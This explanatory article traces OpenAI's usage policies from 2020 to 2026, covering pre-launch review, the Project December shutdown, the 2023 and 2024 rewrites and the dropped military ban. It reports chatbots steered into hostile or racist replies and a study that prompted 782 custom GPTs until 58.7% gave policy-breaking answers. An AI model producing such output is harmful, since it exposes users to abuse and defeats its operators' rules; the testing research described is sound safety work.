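# OpenAI's usage policies from 2020 to 2026

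## Approval before launch, 2020 to 2021

OpenAI's usage policies are the rules that customers must follow when they use its AI models. OpenAI wrote the first of them in 2020 for a small group of software developers, two years before it released ChatGPT. They now apply to everyone who uses its products. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists fourteen revisions between February 2021 and October 2026, and the current version took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI changed both what it forbids and how it checks for violations. The changes are easy to follow in five uses: open-ended chatbots, political campaigning, adult content, advice that normally requires a licensed professional, and military work.

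### GPT-3 and the API

The first rules governed GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that continues whatever text it receives. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes of text, adjusting the model's 175 billion internal numbers, called weights, until it became good at predicting the next word. Jason Rohrer, a game designer whose chatbot OpenAI later cut off from GPT-3, gave an example in an interview on the podcast CodeNewbie. After "I went into the kitchen and peeled myself a", the word "banana" is likely, "orange" somewhat less likely, and "tennis shoe" very unlikely. By making many such predictions in a row, GPT-3 could write a recipe, a poem or one side of a conversation.

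OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets a developer's software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and get the continuation back. Because every request passes through those computers, OpenAI can end a customer's access by revoking the key that identifies the customer's software. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up that power. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own hardware, and the company can't enforce later policy changes on those copies. In 2019, OpenAI first withheld the full version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, for fear of misuse, and then released it.

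A usage policy is also different from a model's trained behaviour. The policy binds customers, on penalty of losing access, while training shapes what the model writes. OpenAI now sets out how it intends its models to behave in a separate document, the *Model Spec* (2025), which describes the usage policies as a complement covering how people should use the API and ChatGPT. A model may produce text that the policy forbids a customer to request, or refuse a request that the policy permits. In 2020 the gap between policy and behaviour was wide. By changing a few lines of introductory text, Rohrer could turn the same GPT-3 from a friendly companion into a character bent on destroying humanity. OpenAI therefore had to rely on rules for customers for much of the control that training provides today.

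### The launch and its two FAQs

The API opened on 11 June 2020 as a private beta that developers had to apply to join. Its early users included the search company Algolia, the study service Quizlet and Reddit. In the launch post, OpenAI (2020) promised to end access for "obviously harmful use-cases", naming harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The company said it was starting with a private beta because it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology.

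OpenAI had three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used them on their own. An API also made it easier to respond to misuse, because OpenAI could adjust access once a harmful application came to light. Since the commercial and safety reasons both favoured an API, it is hard to tell how much each influenced the decision.

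The post's list of frequently asked questions changed within months. A blog's copy from 31 July, *OpenAI API* (2020), preserves the first version. In it, OpenAI promised to cut off uses that cause "physical or mental harm" and said that it had so far vetted each beta user individually and was still developing usage guidelines. The answers don't mention a review of applications.

On 18 September OpenAI rewrote its answers. Applications now had to pass a "mandatory production review process" before reaching users, and OpenAI limited access to approved customers and approved uses. Its focus had moved from who the customer was to what the customer proposed to build. The grounds for ending access grew to include uses intended to cause harm, whether or not harm followed, and applications with too few guardrails against misuse by their end users, which made developers answerable for what other people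 did with their products. The new answers still appear under the original June date, with a note at the bottom recording the update, so readers can easily assume that the review was in place at launch.

### How the review worked

Developers could experiment freely on a small scale. They had to apply for approval once an application served API output to more than five people, as a member of OpenAI's staff explained on the company's forum. Colleagues and beta testers counted towards the five, as did people who never saw the model's text. One developer in the thread wanted GPT-3 only to pick out musicians' names from public comments, for matching against a database, and was also told to apply.

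If a developer skipped the review, OpenAI could revoke their API key immediately and without warning, and might permanently block their account, according to *Going live*, part of Packt's developer handbook *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021). The handbook advised readers to study OpenAI's guidelines before putting much time into an application, though only the review could settle whether OpenAI would allow it.

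The application went in on a web form, the Pre-Launch Review Request, which OpenAI has since retired. It went roughly as follows:

1. The applicant confirmed having read the use case guidelines, gave contact details and summarised the application in no more than five lines.
2. The applicant named the API features involved and the main use, with pricing figures at hand for estimating volume.
3. The applicant supplied a video of up to two minutes for each feature. It had to show several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate, so that reviewers could see what happened when a user strayed.
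4. A section on security covered the maximum length of input and output in tokens (the word fragments in which the model reads and writes), some sample prompts, and the kinds of people who would use the product.
5. The applicant described the safeguards, which might include rate limits, content filters, human checks, monitoring, the handling of personal data and a notice that an AI had written the text.

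OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

According to OpenAI's September FAQ, reviewers considered whether OpenAI currently supported the use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. OpenAI worried most about products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt without restrictions, because such products gave every user access to everything the model could do. Developers could make an application less open-ended by keeping a human in the loop, restricting access, filtering or editing the output, capping its length, monitoring use or confining the application to one topic.

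Safety was the main test in pre-launch review, and originality and commercial promise did not matter. A staff member confirmed the focus on safety when jkane asked about it in the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, and added that a high-level summary of the system would be enough. OpenAI also tried to tell unsuccessful applicants what to change. Developers in the thread still wanted published examples, since they could not tell whether an application in a grey area was "likely to be approved" or had almost no chance.

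OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that more than 300 applications were live by March 2021, together generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI had reviewed all of them, including one that found themes in customer feedback and one that gave a voice to Lucy, a character in a virtual-reality story. Tens of thousands of developers were using the platform, but a refusal rate can't be calculated from these figures because anyone with five users or fewer didn't need to apply. A short video and a summary could show reviewers how a product was designed but little about how it would later be used, so OpenAI also monitored live traffic for misuse and tested applications for weaknesses. It ran a filter that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe, and set it cautiously enough that it flagged a good deal of harmless text.

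### What the use case guidelines allowed

The guidelines sorted applications into three groups. Toby Shevlane gives an example of each in *Structured access* (2022), a paper on how developers can control AI models by hosting them. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and disallowed others, such as spam. It decided on the rest, such as writing social media posts, case by case, according to the sensitivity of the field and other considerations. Tingiris's sample application answered questions only from a file that the developer had written, and Packt's *Addressing potential approval issues* placed it in the group that OpenAI would almost always approve.

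Social media applications were hard to classify. On 26 February 2021 OpenAI amended the guidelines to make clear that it did not permit tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts, and two weeks later it added detailed requirements for applications it reviewed case by case. Developers understood the ban to cover text that was ready to paste. In the forum thread *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, one developer argued that a tool for improving a user's own draft would stay within the spirit of the rule because the user had to supply the raw material. This was the developer's interpretation, not a ruling by OpenAI, but it is consistent with Shevlane's account, which treats social media posts as a matter for individual judgement.

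Other limits were exact. OpenAI "sometimes" approved summarisers if they accepted no more than a paragraph, which it defined as 150 tokens (a little over 100 English words), and used the content filter to keep out unsafe text. A developer quoted this rule in *Confused with the use case guideline* and asked whether the cap applied to the user's whole text or to each API call. The developer understood from the replies that splitting a 600-token passage into four calls might be acceptable. If so, the cap did little to limit what a user could summarise.

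Chatbots caused the most friction. Shevlane reports that OpenAI did not want developers to build open-ended ones, although its documentation suggested that a bot limited to mathematics questions would probably be approved. One forum answer, in *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?*, objected that people might become attached to the bot, misuse it, or ask it for medical or legal advice. A reply in another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, quoted OpenAI's documentation on the risks, such as a bot giving false information in a medical emergency or encouraging self-harm, prejudice or violence. The guidelines therefore required chatbots to have a clear business purpose or clear value for the user.

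The developer who had started that thread was not persuaded. The developer argued that a character in a game misleads nobody about anything that matters, and that the ban on "non-platonic" replies looked like protection for OpenAI's reputation. The rules had also changed when the developer's own product was half built, and OpenAI no longer allowed it. Another participant's team had built a general-knowledge bot without content filters. When the team asked it whether certain racist words were racist, it repeatedly answered that they were not. The developer's complaint about shifting rules is hard to answer, but the unfiltered bot's replies weaken the complaint that the risks were imaginary.

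### Project December

Rohrer's chatbot service, Project December, became a public test of these rules. He wrote it in August 2020, and Jason Fagone described it in *The Jessica Simulation*, published in the San Francisco Chronicle on 23 July 2021. Rohrer accessed GPT-3 with a beta tester's login that he was not supposed to have, which a Twitter follower had sent him. Visitors paid five dollars for an account. They could talk to ready-made characters, including a friendly companion named Samantha, or create their own from a short description and a sample line of speech. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used old messages from his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier, to create a simulation of her, and his first conversation with it lasted ten hours.

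The article brought a rush of interest, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Within days of the article's publication, the company raised concerns that users could train bots to be racist or overtly sexual, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). It told him to dilute the project or close it. Its terms included an automated monitoring tool. In the podcast interview, given before he lost access, Rohrer said OpenAI had demanded that he record all conversations and flag some. He refused. On 1 September 2021 he posted a screenshot of OpenAI's email ending his access and, as NDTV reported, called the company's staff "unimaginative, uncurious people".

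Rohrer's main argument was about privacy. He called talking to a bot "the most private conversation you can have" because no other person took part, and he said consenting adults could decide for themselves what to type. He also thought OpenAI's fears were overblown. By his account, its staff worried that a depressed user might ask the bot about suicide and get encouragement, or that an undecided voter might ask it whom to vote for. He agreed that the first would be horrible but found the second silly. More broadly, he complained that OpenAI's rules were blocking most of the inventive uses of its model.

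OpenAI made nobody available to the Chronicle and did not respond to The Register, the technology site that first reported the shutdown, so its concerns are known mainly through Rohrer. A commentator for The Next Web (2021) defended the decision, arguing that declining to support what the article called a "snake oil project" did not show a lack of curiosity, and objected to exaggerated claims about what GPT-3 could do.

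The outcome is unsurprising given OpenAI's published criteria. Project December let strangers write a bot's character and steer it to any subject, and OpenAI had listed active monitoring among its safeguards since September 2020. Rohrer's objection still has some force, since a monitoring tool would have exposed very intimate conversations like Barbeau's to scrutiny. But those conversations were already passing through OpenAI's servers, so users never had the privacy of a program running on their own computer. The delay is more awkward for the review system, because the service had been open to the public for about a year, and Rohrer himself attributed its survival to "flying under OpenAI's radar".

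The ban cut off access only to models on OpenAI's servers. Project December could also run on GPT-2, and Rohrer had connected it to GPT-J, a model that the research group EleutherAI had released openly. OpenAI could not withdraw either model. Samantha ran for a while on weaker and less convincing models, until Rohrer chose to shut the bot down.

### The end of the waitlist

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI removed the waitlist, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) presented this as a sign that the company considered GPT-3 safe enough, and easy enough to monitor, for wider use. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter. Developers still needed OpenAI's approval before their applications went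 live, a requirement that lasted until October 2022.

Three days earlier OpenAI had renamed the use case guidelines "usage guidelines" and added a section on content. Until then the document had dealt mainly with kinds of application. The content guidelines dealt with kinds of text, so a writing tool that had passed review could still fall foul of them if its developer knowingly let a customer produce campaign leaflets. They had nine categories:

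| Category | What OpenAI banned |
|---|---|
| Hate | Expressing or encouraging hatred based on identity |
| Harassment | Threatening, harassing or bullying an individual |
| Violence | Promoting or glorifying violence, or revelling in others' suffering |
| Self-harm | Encouraging or depicting suicide, cutting or eating disorders |
| Adult | Sexually arousing material and promotion of sexual services, except sex education and wellness |
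| Political | Attempts to influence the political process, and campaign material |
| Spam | Unsolicited bulk content |
| Deception | False or misleading content, such as fraud and disinformation |
| Malware | Ransomware, keyloggers, viruses and other harmful software |

OpenAI said it banned adult content because its system could not yet "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use". It intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories as its filters improved, but adult content was the only one it named. Read literally, the political ban covered a citizen's letter to a legislator as well as a party's advertising, and it had no exception like the one for sex education. The nine categories did not include professional advice or military use, although OpenAI was already wary of open-ended chatbots partly because they might give medical or legal advice.

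## From approval to monitoring, 2022 to 2023

By the end of 2022 OpenAI had stopped reviewing applications before launch and instead looked for violations in those already running.

### What OpenAI learned from misuse

On 3 March 2022 OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, an account of its first two years of running the API. The company said it had stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a wider range of purposes than it had expected. It had prepared for influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) and for malware written with Codex, its code-generating model. It also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and with people who used GPT-3 to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to act on some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

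OpenAI's early safeguards included a limit on how much text an application could generate, because people in past influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. OpenAI then tried longer outputs in a pilot and found that the limits had "little effect on policy violations". It came to think that short text, which a length limit doesn't stop, might be the greater risk because it can amplify a misleading story or draw more people to it. The pilot is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI published neither the violation rates nor the number of customers, and the customers it picked may have behaved better than most.

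OpenAI also didn't break down the hundreds of actors by type of misuse. Some may have been developers and others users of somebody else's application. OpenAI didn't disclose how many its reviewers had caught and how many it had found by monitoring, so the figure doesn't show whether pre-launch review was working. The company said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Two years later, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the rules of 30 AI developers and found that they still rarely disclosed how they enforced them.

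For monitoring, OpenAI had built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It acknowledged that classifying individual outputs reliably was difficult, but it would soon rely on such tools much more.

### The end of pre-launch approval

OpenAI was already simplifying its rules. In January 2022 it shortened its guidelines for copywriting and article-writing tools, according to its changelog. On 9 March it reorganised the document around "App Review", the new name for pre-launch review. At some point it also replaced the long request form with a simplified one, though developers still had to wait for an answer.

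In this period, OpenAI's *Sharing & Publication Policy* set a stricter rule for social media applications, requiring developers to get approval before they began building one. They could show an unapproved idea at a hackathon or to investors if they made its status clear. The rule still allowed for approval, whereas in 2021 OpenAI had banned tools that generated tweets and Instagram posts.

On 7 June OpenAI reorganized the guidelines again, grouping applications into categories and listing the requirements for each. Borderline products remained a problem throughout the App Review period. In the forum thread *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?*, a developer planning an application with storytelling and fantasy violence believed that OpenAI considered all chatbots "high risk". The developer eventually got help by emailing OpenAI's support staff.

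The larger change came on 25 October, when OpenAI let developers launch as soon as they had submitted their application. OpenAI's registration form, which is undated but matches this rule, was much shorter than the original request. Developers wrote about two sentences on the product and supplied one screen recording of under two minutes. They no longer had to demonstrate an inappropriate input or list their token limits, and they could choose which safety features to mention. They had to confirm that the product complied with the policy and that they were sending end-user IDs. An end-user ID is a label on each request that identifies which of the product's users it came from, so that OpenAI can trace a violation to one person instead of blaming the whole product.

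OpenAI called this an "outcomes-based approach" but did not define the phrase in the changelog. The phrase probably meant that OpenAI would judge an application by what people did with it, and no longer by design features such as a cap on length. The pilot on long text is consistent with this reading.

Developers in the thread *New Open AI App Review Process* saw both benefit and risk in the change. One recalled long delays under the old system and described the new one as a kind of self-assessment, with developers launching at their own risk. Another was wary of spending months on a product "only to discover I misunderstood the rules" after release, and a third wanted OpenAI to offer approval in principle. OpenAI had previously refused products before launch, but now a developer might learn of a problem only after customers had come to depend on the product. On the registration form, OpenAI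 offered to answer questions by email.

Two weeks later, on 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring registration and said it would monitor for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". Developers could now launch without telling OpenAI what they had built, so the company had to work out what their products did from their traffic.

### Why OpenAI made the change

OpenAI gave only general reasons for the change. When it removed the waitlist, it said it expected to keep streamlining the process for developers as its safeguards improved. In the March 2022 post, it said it wanted its safety requirements to be effective while "minimizing excessive friction". The changelog entries for October and November describe the new procedure but don't explain why OpenAI adopted it.

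Scale was probably another reason, because each application reviewed took up staff time. Money may have mattered too, since OpenAI charged by the amount of text processed and earned little from a product awaiting approval. OpenAI did not cite either reason.

The misuse findings support a better safety argument for monitoring. A writing tool's traffic may reveal racist role-play that a developer's demonstration video would not. However, monitoring catches a violation only after it has happened. When OpenAI dropped the old system, it gave up the chance to make developers add safeguards before the public used their products.

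On 30 November, three weeks after ending registration, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI would have had difficulty defending a refusal to allow other companies' open-ended chatbots while offering its own to the public. The timing suggests a connection, but OpenAI did not link the two decisions, and it had been loosening the process since well before October.

### The policy of February 2023

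On 15 February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on kinds of application with its rules on kinds of content. It told developers on its forum that the aim was to make the policies "more clear and concise". The new usage policies applied to everyone who used the company's models, tools and services, including both developers and the public using ChatGPT.

The list of disallowed uses, preserved in a copy of OpenAI's text on another website, had fourteen entries. The prohibitions on hateful, harassing and violent content, malware and deception carried over from the 2021 content guidelines. Entries with no counterpart in those guidelines included illegal activity, the exploitation of children, violations of privacy, "high risk government decision-making", and activity with a high risk of physical or economic harm.

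OpenAI widened the ban on adult content to cover "adult industries, and dating apps". Read literally, this stopped a dating service from using GPT-3 even to correct spelling in users' profiles. OpenAI also narrowed its political rule from the 2021 ban on any content that attempted to influence the political process to a ban on "political campaigning or lobbying". An opinion essay on tax policy no longer clearly broke the rule, although a letter urging a legislator to vote for a bill might still count as lobbying.

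Professional advice got its own rules for the first time, and they differed by field:

- **Law.** OpenAI banned the unauthorised practice of law, and tailored legal advice unless a qualified person reviewed the information.
- **Finance.** It banned tailored financial advice on the same condition.
- **Health.** It banned telling people that they did or did not have a condition, and giving instructions on how to cure or treat one.

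The health rule had no exception for professional review. As worded, it barred a clinic from using the model to tell a patient about a diagnosis even if a doctor checked every message, while a law firm could send tailored advice that a lawyer had checked. Applications could still give general information in all three fields. For example, an application could explain how a type of lease works, but needed a qualified reviewer before telling a particular tenant whether to sign one. Few other companies had such an explicit rule. By April 2024, eight of the 30 policies Klyman examined expressly banned medical advice, and nine banned political content.

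OpenAI also required developers to disclose their use of AI. Consumer products in medicine, finance and law, and products that wrote or summarised news, had to carry a disclaimer about the use of AI and its possible limitations. Chatbots and other automated systems had to disclose that they were AI. A product that simulated another person needed that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody", unless it was a chatbot depicting a historical public figure.

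Writers had a similar duty under the *Sharing & Publication Policy*, which predates the rewrite. Anyone who published a book written partly with the API had to disclose the model's role clearly enough that no reader could miss it, for instance in a foreword. OpenAI supplied a sample statement in which the author took "ultimate responsibility" for the text.

### What the new rules meant for chatbots

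In 2021, a developer who wanted to offer an open-ended companion chatbot had to show OpenAI's reviewers that it had a clear purpose, and they would probably have rejected it. From February 2023, the developer could launch it without asking for approval, because being open-ended was no longer a reason to refuse it. Even a service that imitated users' dead relatives, as Project December had done, could comply by labelling the imitation as simulated.

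The developer still had to control what the chatbot wrote. Sexual conversation fell under the ban on adult content, so a romantic companion could easily break the rules. A chatbot could also violate the health rule by identifying a rash that a user described. OpenAI had once limited these risks by restricting chatbots to narrow subjects. It now allowed any subject and prohibited particular kinds of answers, which gave developers far more freedom but made compliance harder to guarantee.

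OpenAI offered developers a free moderation endpoint, a service that checks text for harmful content. It also built some of its rules into its models. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, it reduced the amount of inappropriate erotic text in the training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests, such as direct requests for illicit advice, according to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by Klyman. These measures suit some rules better than others. Hate speech is often recognisable from the text alone, but a leaflet for a school fair may differ from one for a candidate's rally by only a few words, and a tailored investment plan looks much the same whether or not an adviser has reviewed it.

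### Enforcement by contract

Under the February policy, OpenAI could ask a customer to change a product that broke the rules, and could suspend or close the account after repeated or serious violations. By August, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) also committed the company to "reasonable efforts" to notify business customers and give them a chance to fix the problem before a suspension or termination.

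The same terms placed most of the responsibility for an application on the business that built it. The business was responsible for everything its users did through the product and had to check that the model's output was accurate and suitable, with human review where appropriate. If a third party sued OpenAI over the application or a breach of the usage policies, the business had to cover OpenAI's costs. This gave developers a strong financial reason to police their own products after OpenAI stopped approving them. OpenAI could process customers' text to enforce its policies, but not to develop or improve its services.

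### The ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI's 2022 use case policy had already banned products for "illegal or harmful industries", including weapons development and warfare. The policy of 15 February 2023 replaced it, and the surviving copy has an entry for activity with a "high risk of physical harm" but no examples beneath it. By 8 May the live page included "Military and warfare", which The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) quoted. The changelog has no entry between 15 February 2023 and 10 January 2024, so OpenAI appears to have revised the page without recording the change. If so, it did this between 15 February and 8 May, possibly in March. Alternatively, the February page may already have had the examples and the copy may have lost them, for instance because readers had to click to expand them.

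The military wording was one of several examples added to the policy. Others included disinformation, under deceptive activity, and migration and asylum, under government decision-making. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces part of the later text, which lists "Weapons development" next to "Military and warfare".

OpenAI would not explain how it would enforce the ban. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the US military and intelligence services, said he expected technology like ChatGPT to help predict things that human analysts might miss. When The Intercept asked OpenAI about his remarks and about enforcement, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which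 studies the social effects of AI, took this as evidence of "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves".

Chudoba was describing an expectation, not an existing contract, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI was ignoring a violation. But it shows how much the ban depended on OpenAI's willingness to enforce it, since a military agency no longer had to submit its application for review, and a request to summarise a report may look the same whether it comes from an intelligence analyst or a student. The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) that the wording stayed in the policy until 10 January 2024.

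## The universal policies of January 2024

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced its long list of disallowed uses with four short rules for everyone and two longer lists for people who build products. It called the short rules universal policies:

1. Comply with the law, for example on privacy, regulated activities and the protection of children.
2. Don't use the service to harm yourself or others, for example by promoting suicide, developing or using weapons, injuring people or destroying property.
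3. Don't use the output to harm others, for example through scams, bullying, defamation or the promotion of hatred.
4. Don't circumvent OpenAI's safeguards.

The fourth rule had exceptions, which appear in a copy of the rules published by another company, WiredWhite. Outside experts OpenAI had recruited to look for weaknesses could test the safeguards, and so could researchers who followed OpenAI's publication policy.

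One of the longer lists applied to developers using the API. The other applied to people building GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT introduced in late 2023. Builders can make a GPT without programming by writing instructions in ordinary language, and can add documents or connect it to outside services. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) lists several rules for builders, who could not ask users for sensitive identifiers, act on a user's behalf without authorisation, misrepresent what a GPT was for or aim one at children under 13. The GPT Store, OpenAI's marketplace for GPTs, had further rules, including bans on profanity in names and graphic violence in logos.

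In its changelog, OpenAI described the new text as clearer and more specific to each service, but the text also changed what OpenAI allowed. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were "easy to remember and apply", because people all over the world now used its tools and could build GPTs. The layered design suits that aim, since someone who only wanted help planning a holiday no longer had to read rules about credit decisions.

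### Who could do what

The differences between the layers are clearest in the builders' lists. Lunar AI (2024), a company that adapted the policy for its own service, reproduces most of both lists with the names changed. Together with Bai's account of the store rules, they give the following picture:

| Use | Ordinary ChatGPT user | API developer | GPT builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored medical advice | No specific rule | Allowed if a qualified professional reviewed it and the product disclosed its use of AI | Banned |
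| Political campaigning | No specific rule | Banned | Banned |
| Sexually explicit content | No specific rule, except the ban on sexualising children | Banned, except for science and education | Banned, except for science and education |
| Romantic companions | No specific rule | No specific rule, unless sexually suggestive | Banned from the GPT Store |

Under the January 2024 policies, a person with a rash could ask ChatGPT whether it was shingles without breaking any rule on medical advice. An API developer could sell a service that answered the question if a qualified professional reviewed each answer and the service disclosed its use of AI and the AI's limitations. This was looser than the 2023 health rule, and a clinic could now send patients the model's assessments once a doctor had checked them. Someone building a GPT could have it explain what shingles is but not advise a particular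 person, even if the builder was a doctor. This is probably because ChatGPT replies directly to a GPT's users, so the builder cannot have a professional check the answer first.

As a result, the same question was acceptable in plain ChatGPT but against the rules in a GPT designed to answer it. OpenAI mainly regulated what people offered to others, and left what they asked on their own behalf largely to the law, the general rules on harm and the training of its models.

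The same division eased the political rule for individuals. Someone could now ask ChatGPT to draft a letter urging a legislator to support a bill without risking a breach of the ban on lobbying, though a company offering a tool for writing such letters still risked one. For builders, the ban explicitly covered campaign material personalised for particular voters or aimed at demographic groups. Builders also could not discourage people from voting or mislead them about how to vote.

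OpenAI replaced the 2023 ban on adult industries and dating apps with a rule against building tools unsuitable for minors. A dating service could now use the model to correct spelling in customers' profiles. A novelist who asked ChatGPT for an explicit scene broke none of the universal policies, though the model might well refuse to write it.

Open-ended chatbots remained acceptable but still had to disclose that they were AI, unless this was obvious from the context. A company could offer a romantic companion through the API if it kept the conversation free of sexual content, but OpenAI did not allow such companions in its own store.

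### The end of the ban on "military and warfare"

The new policy still listed developing or using weapons as an example of harming others, but OpenAI had removed the words "military and warfare", which the old policy had listed alongside weapons development. The Intercept reported the deletion on 12 January and pointed out that OpenAI had not announced it. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* includes screenshots of both versions.

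Felix at first said the change was part of the effort to make the policy easier to remember, and called "Don't harm others" a broad principle that people could easily grasp. He declined to say whether that principle ruled out all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure others, destroy property or breach a system's security without authorisation.

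Felix gave a second reason in a later email, writing that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work and citing a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said the update's goal was "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". The second reason explains the deletion better than readability does, because "military and warfare" was already short and easy to understand.

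It is less clear that the old wording was an obstacle to the DARPA project. Read strictly, it banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave military activity as an example, and a program that finds flaws in software carries little such risk. But The Intercept read it as a blanket ban, and OpenAI would have found it awkward to defend a Pentagon contract while that wording was on its website.

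Three experts quoted in The Intercept criticised the change. Heidy Khlaaf, engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, had warned of the risks of military use in a 2022 paper written with OpenAI researchers. She argued that OpenAI had moved its emphasis from safety to legality, and that developing weapons and waging war can both be lawful. She said that language models invent facts and reproduce biases, so using them in warfare would make operations less precise and kill more civilians.

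Khlaaf's point about legality doesn't hold for weapons. The weapons ban was part of the rule against harm, separate from the rule about obeying the law, so a lawful arms manufacturer still could not use ChatGPT to design a missile. Her point is stronger for other military work. An army that used the model to summarise intelligence reports broke no explicit rule, as long as it obeyed the law and the summaries did not contribute to a prohibited harm. If a false statement in a summary led the army to attack the wrong building, it would be hard to say whether it had used the model to injure people.

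Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought the new wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons in a narrow sense. She called the distinction "disingenuous" because a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it. The text supports her reading, since it named weapons, injury and destruction but not the software that directs troops or keeps them supplied. Felix did not rule out such software when given the chance.

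Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute objected to the timing, given the use of AI systems to target civilians in Gaza, and said the policy's vague wording made it unclear how OpenAI would enforce it. OpenAI had already refused to explain how it enforced the older, plainer ban, but that ban had given critics a clear standard to hold the company to. Myers West and Suchman also noted that Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, resold OpenAI's software.

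The change most clearly benefited routine military office work. The Intercept found GPTs suggesting that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. The text of the new policy did not forbid this use, which had been at best doubtful under the old one.

### Defence work in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's military work soon went beyond cybersecurity tools. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of drones and other military systems, to improve defences against hostile drones, with its models helping operators understand incoming data more quickly. In June 2025 the US Department of Defense announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million for prototypes for both warfighting and administration. In its own announcement, OpenAI mentioned health care for service members, procurement data and cyber defence, and said that every use had to comply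 with its usage policies.

The Anduril partnership tested the distinction that Suchman had criticised. It was unclear whether software counted as part of a weapon if it helped an operator track a drone that another system then shot down. A drone is also property, and the rule against destroying property had no stated exception for self-defence. OpenAI could argue that the work protected people from harm, but it would be relying on its own interpretation of a very general rule. It later required national security uses to receive its review and approval.

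### What outsiders could learn about enforcement

OpenAI's policy was among the most detailed of the 30 in Klyman's 2024 study. Klyman identified 127 distinct restrictions in the policies and recorded which each developer had adopted. OpenAI had 46, the same number as Cohere, and only Anthropic had more, with 69. The average among companies that kept their models' weights private was 20. OpenAI was one of seven developers that explicitly banned weapons-related content and one of five that restricted surveillance.

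Counting restrictions is a poor way to measure strictness, as Klyman acknowledges, and it works especially poorly for OpenAI's layered policy. The coding records whether a policy mentions a restriction but not whom it binds, so a ban on political campaigning counts the same whether it covers every user or only people who build products. Klyman also points out that an AI developer could negotiate separate terms with a weapons manufacturer, so a prohibition in the public policy might not apply to that customer.

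Klyman cites a 2023 survey of ten leading developers, which found that only three disclosed how they enforced their policies and only two gave users any justification for enforcement. By May 2024, ten of 14 developers disclosed at least some general details of enforcement, and eight disclosed whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had never taken action under its generative AI policy. Klyman suggests that some companies may publish such policies largely for public relations, since an unenforced policy costs them nothing. But even a weakly enforced policy can influence behaviour, because businesses tend to avoid legal risk and most people do not want to produce prohibited material. Strict enforcement, however, can lead to bans on researchers who test models for flaws.

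The GPT Store gave outsiders a rare chance to check how well OpenAI enforced its policies. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that bots with names such as "Korean Girlfriend" and "Virtual Sweetheart" appeared there within two days of its opening, despite the ban on GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". OpenAI told Al-Sibai, a reporter at Futurism, that it used automatic and manual systems to check GPTs and removed those that broke the rules "as we see them", but Al-Sibai could still find many obvious violations with a quick look through the store. The bots' names made their purpose clear, so OpenAI could have caught them without reading any conversations.

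Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) later ran a much larger test, reported in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, of 782 GPTs in three areas that the policy addressed: romance, cybersecurity and academic work. They wrote prompts to elicit violations, sent them to each GPT automatically and had a language model judge the replies. The model's verdicts closely matched those of human reviewers, scoring 0.975 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. Of the GPTs tested, 58.7% gave at least one reply that broke the policy.

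The researchers chose areas where violations were likely and failed a GPT for a single bad reply, so that figure doesn't mean that most GPTs in the store regularly broke the rules. They also gave similar prompts to the underlying models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and concluded that most violations came from the models and that customisation tended to amplify them. Reviewing a GPT's name and instructions would therefore miss much of the problem. The finding is also harder to interpret because OpenAI banned builders from promoting academic dishonesty but had no such rule for ordinary users, so an essay written for a student could count as a violation in a GPT but break no specific rule in ChatGPT itself.

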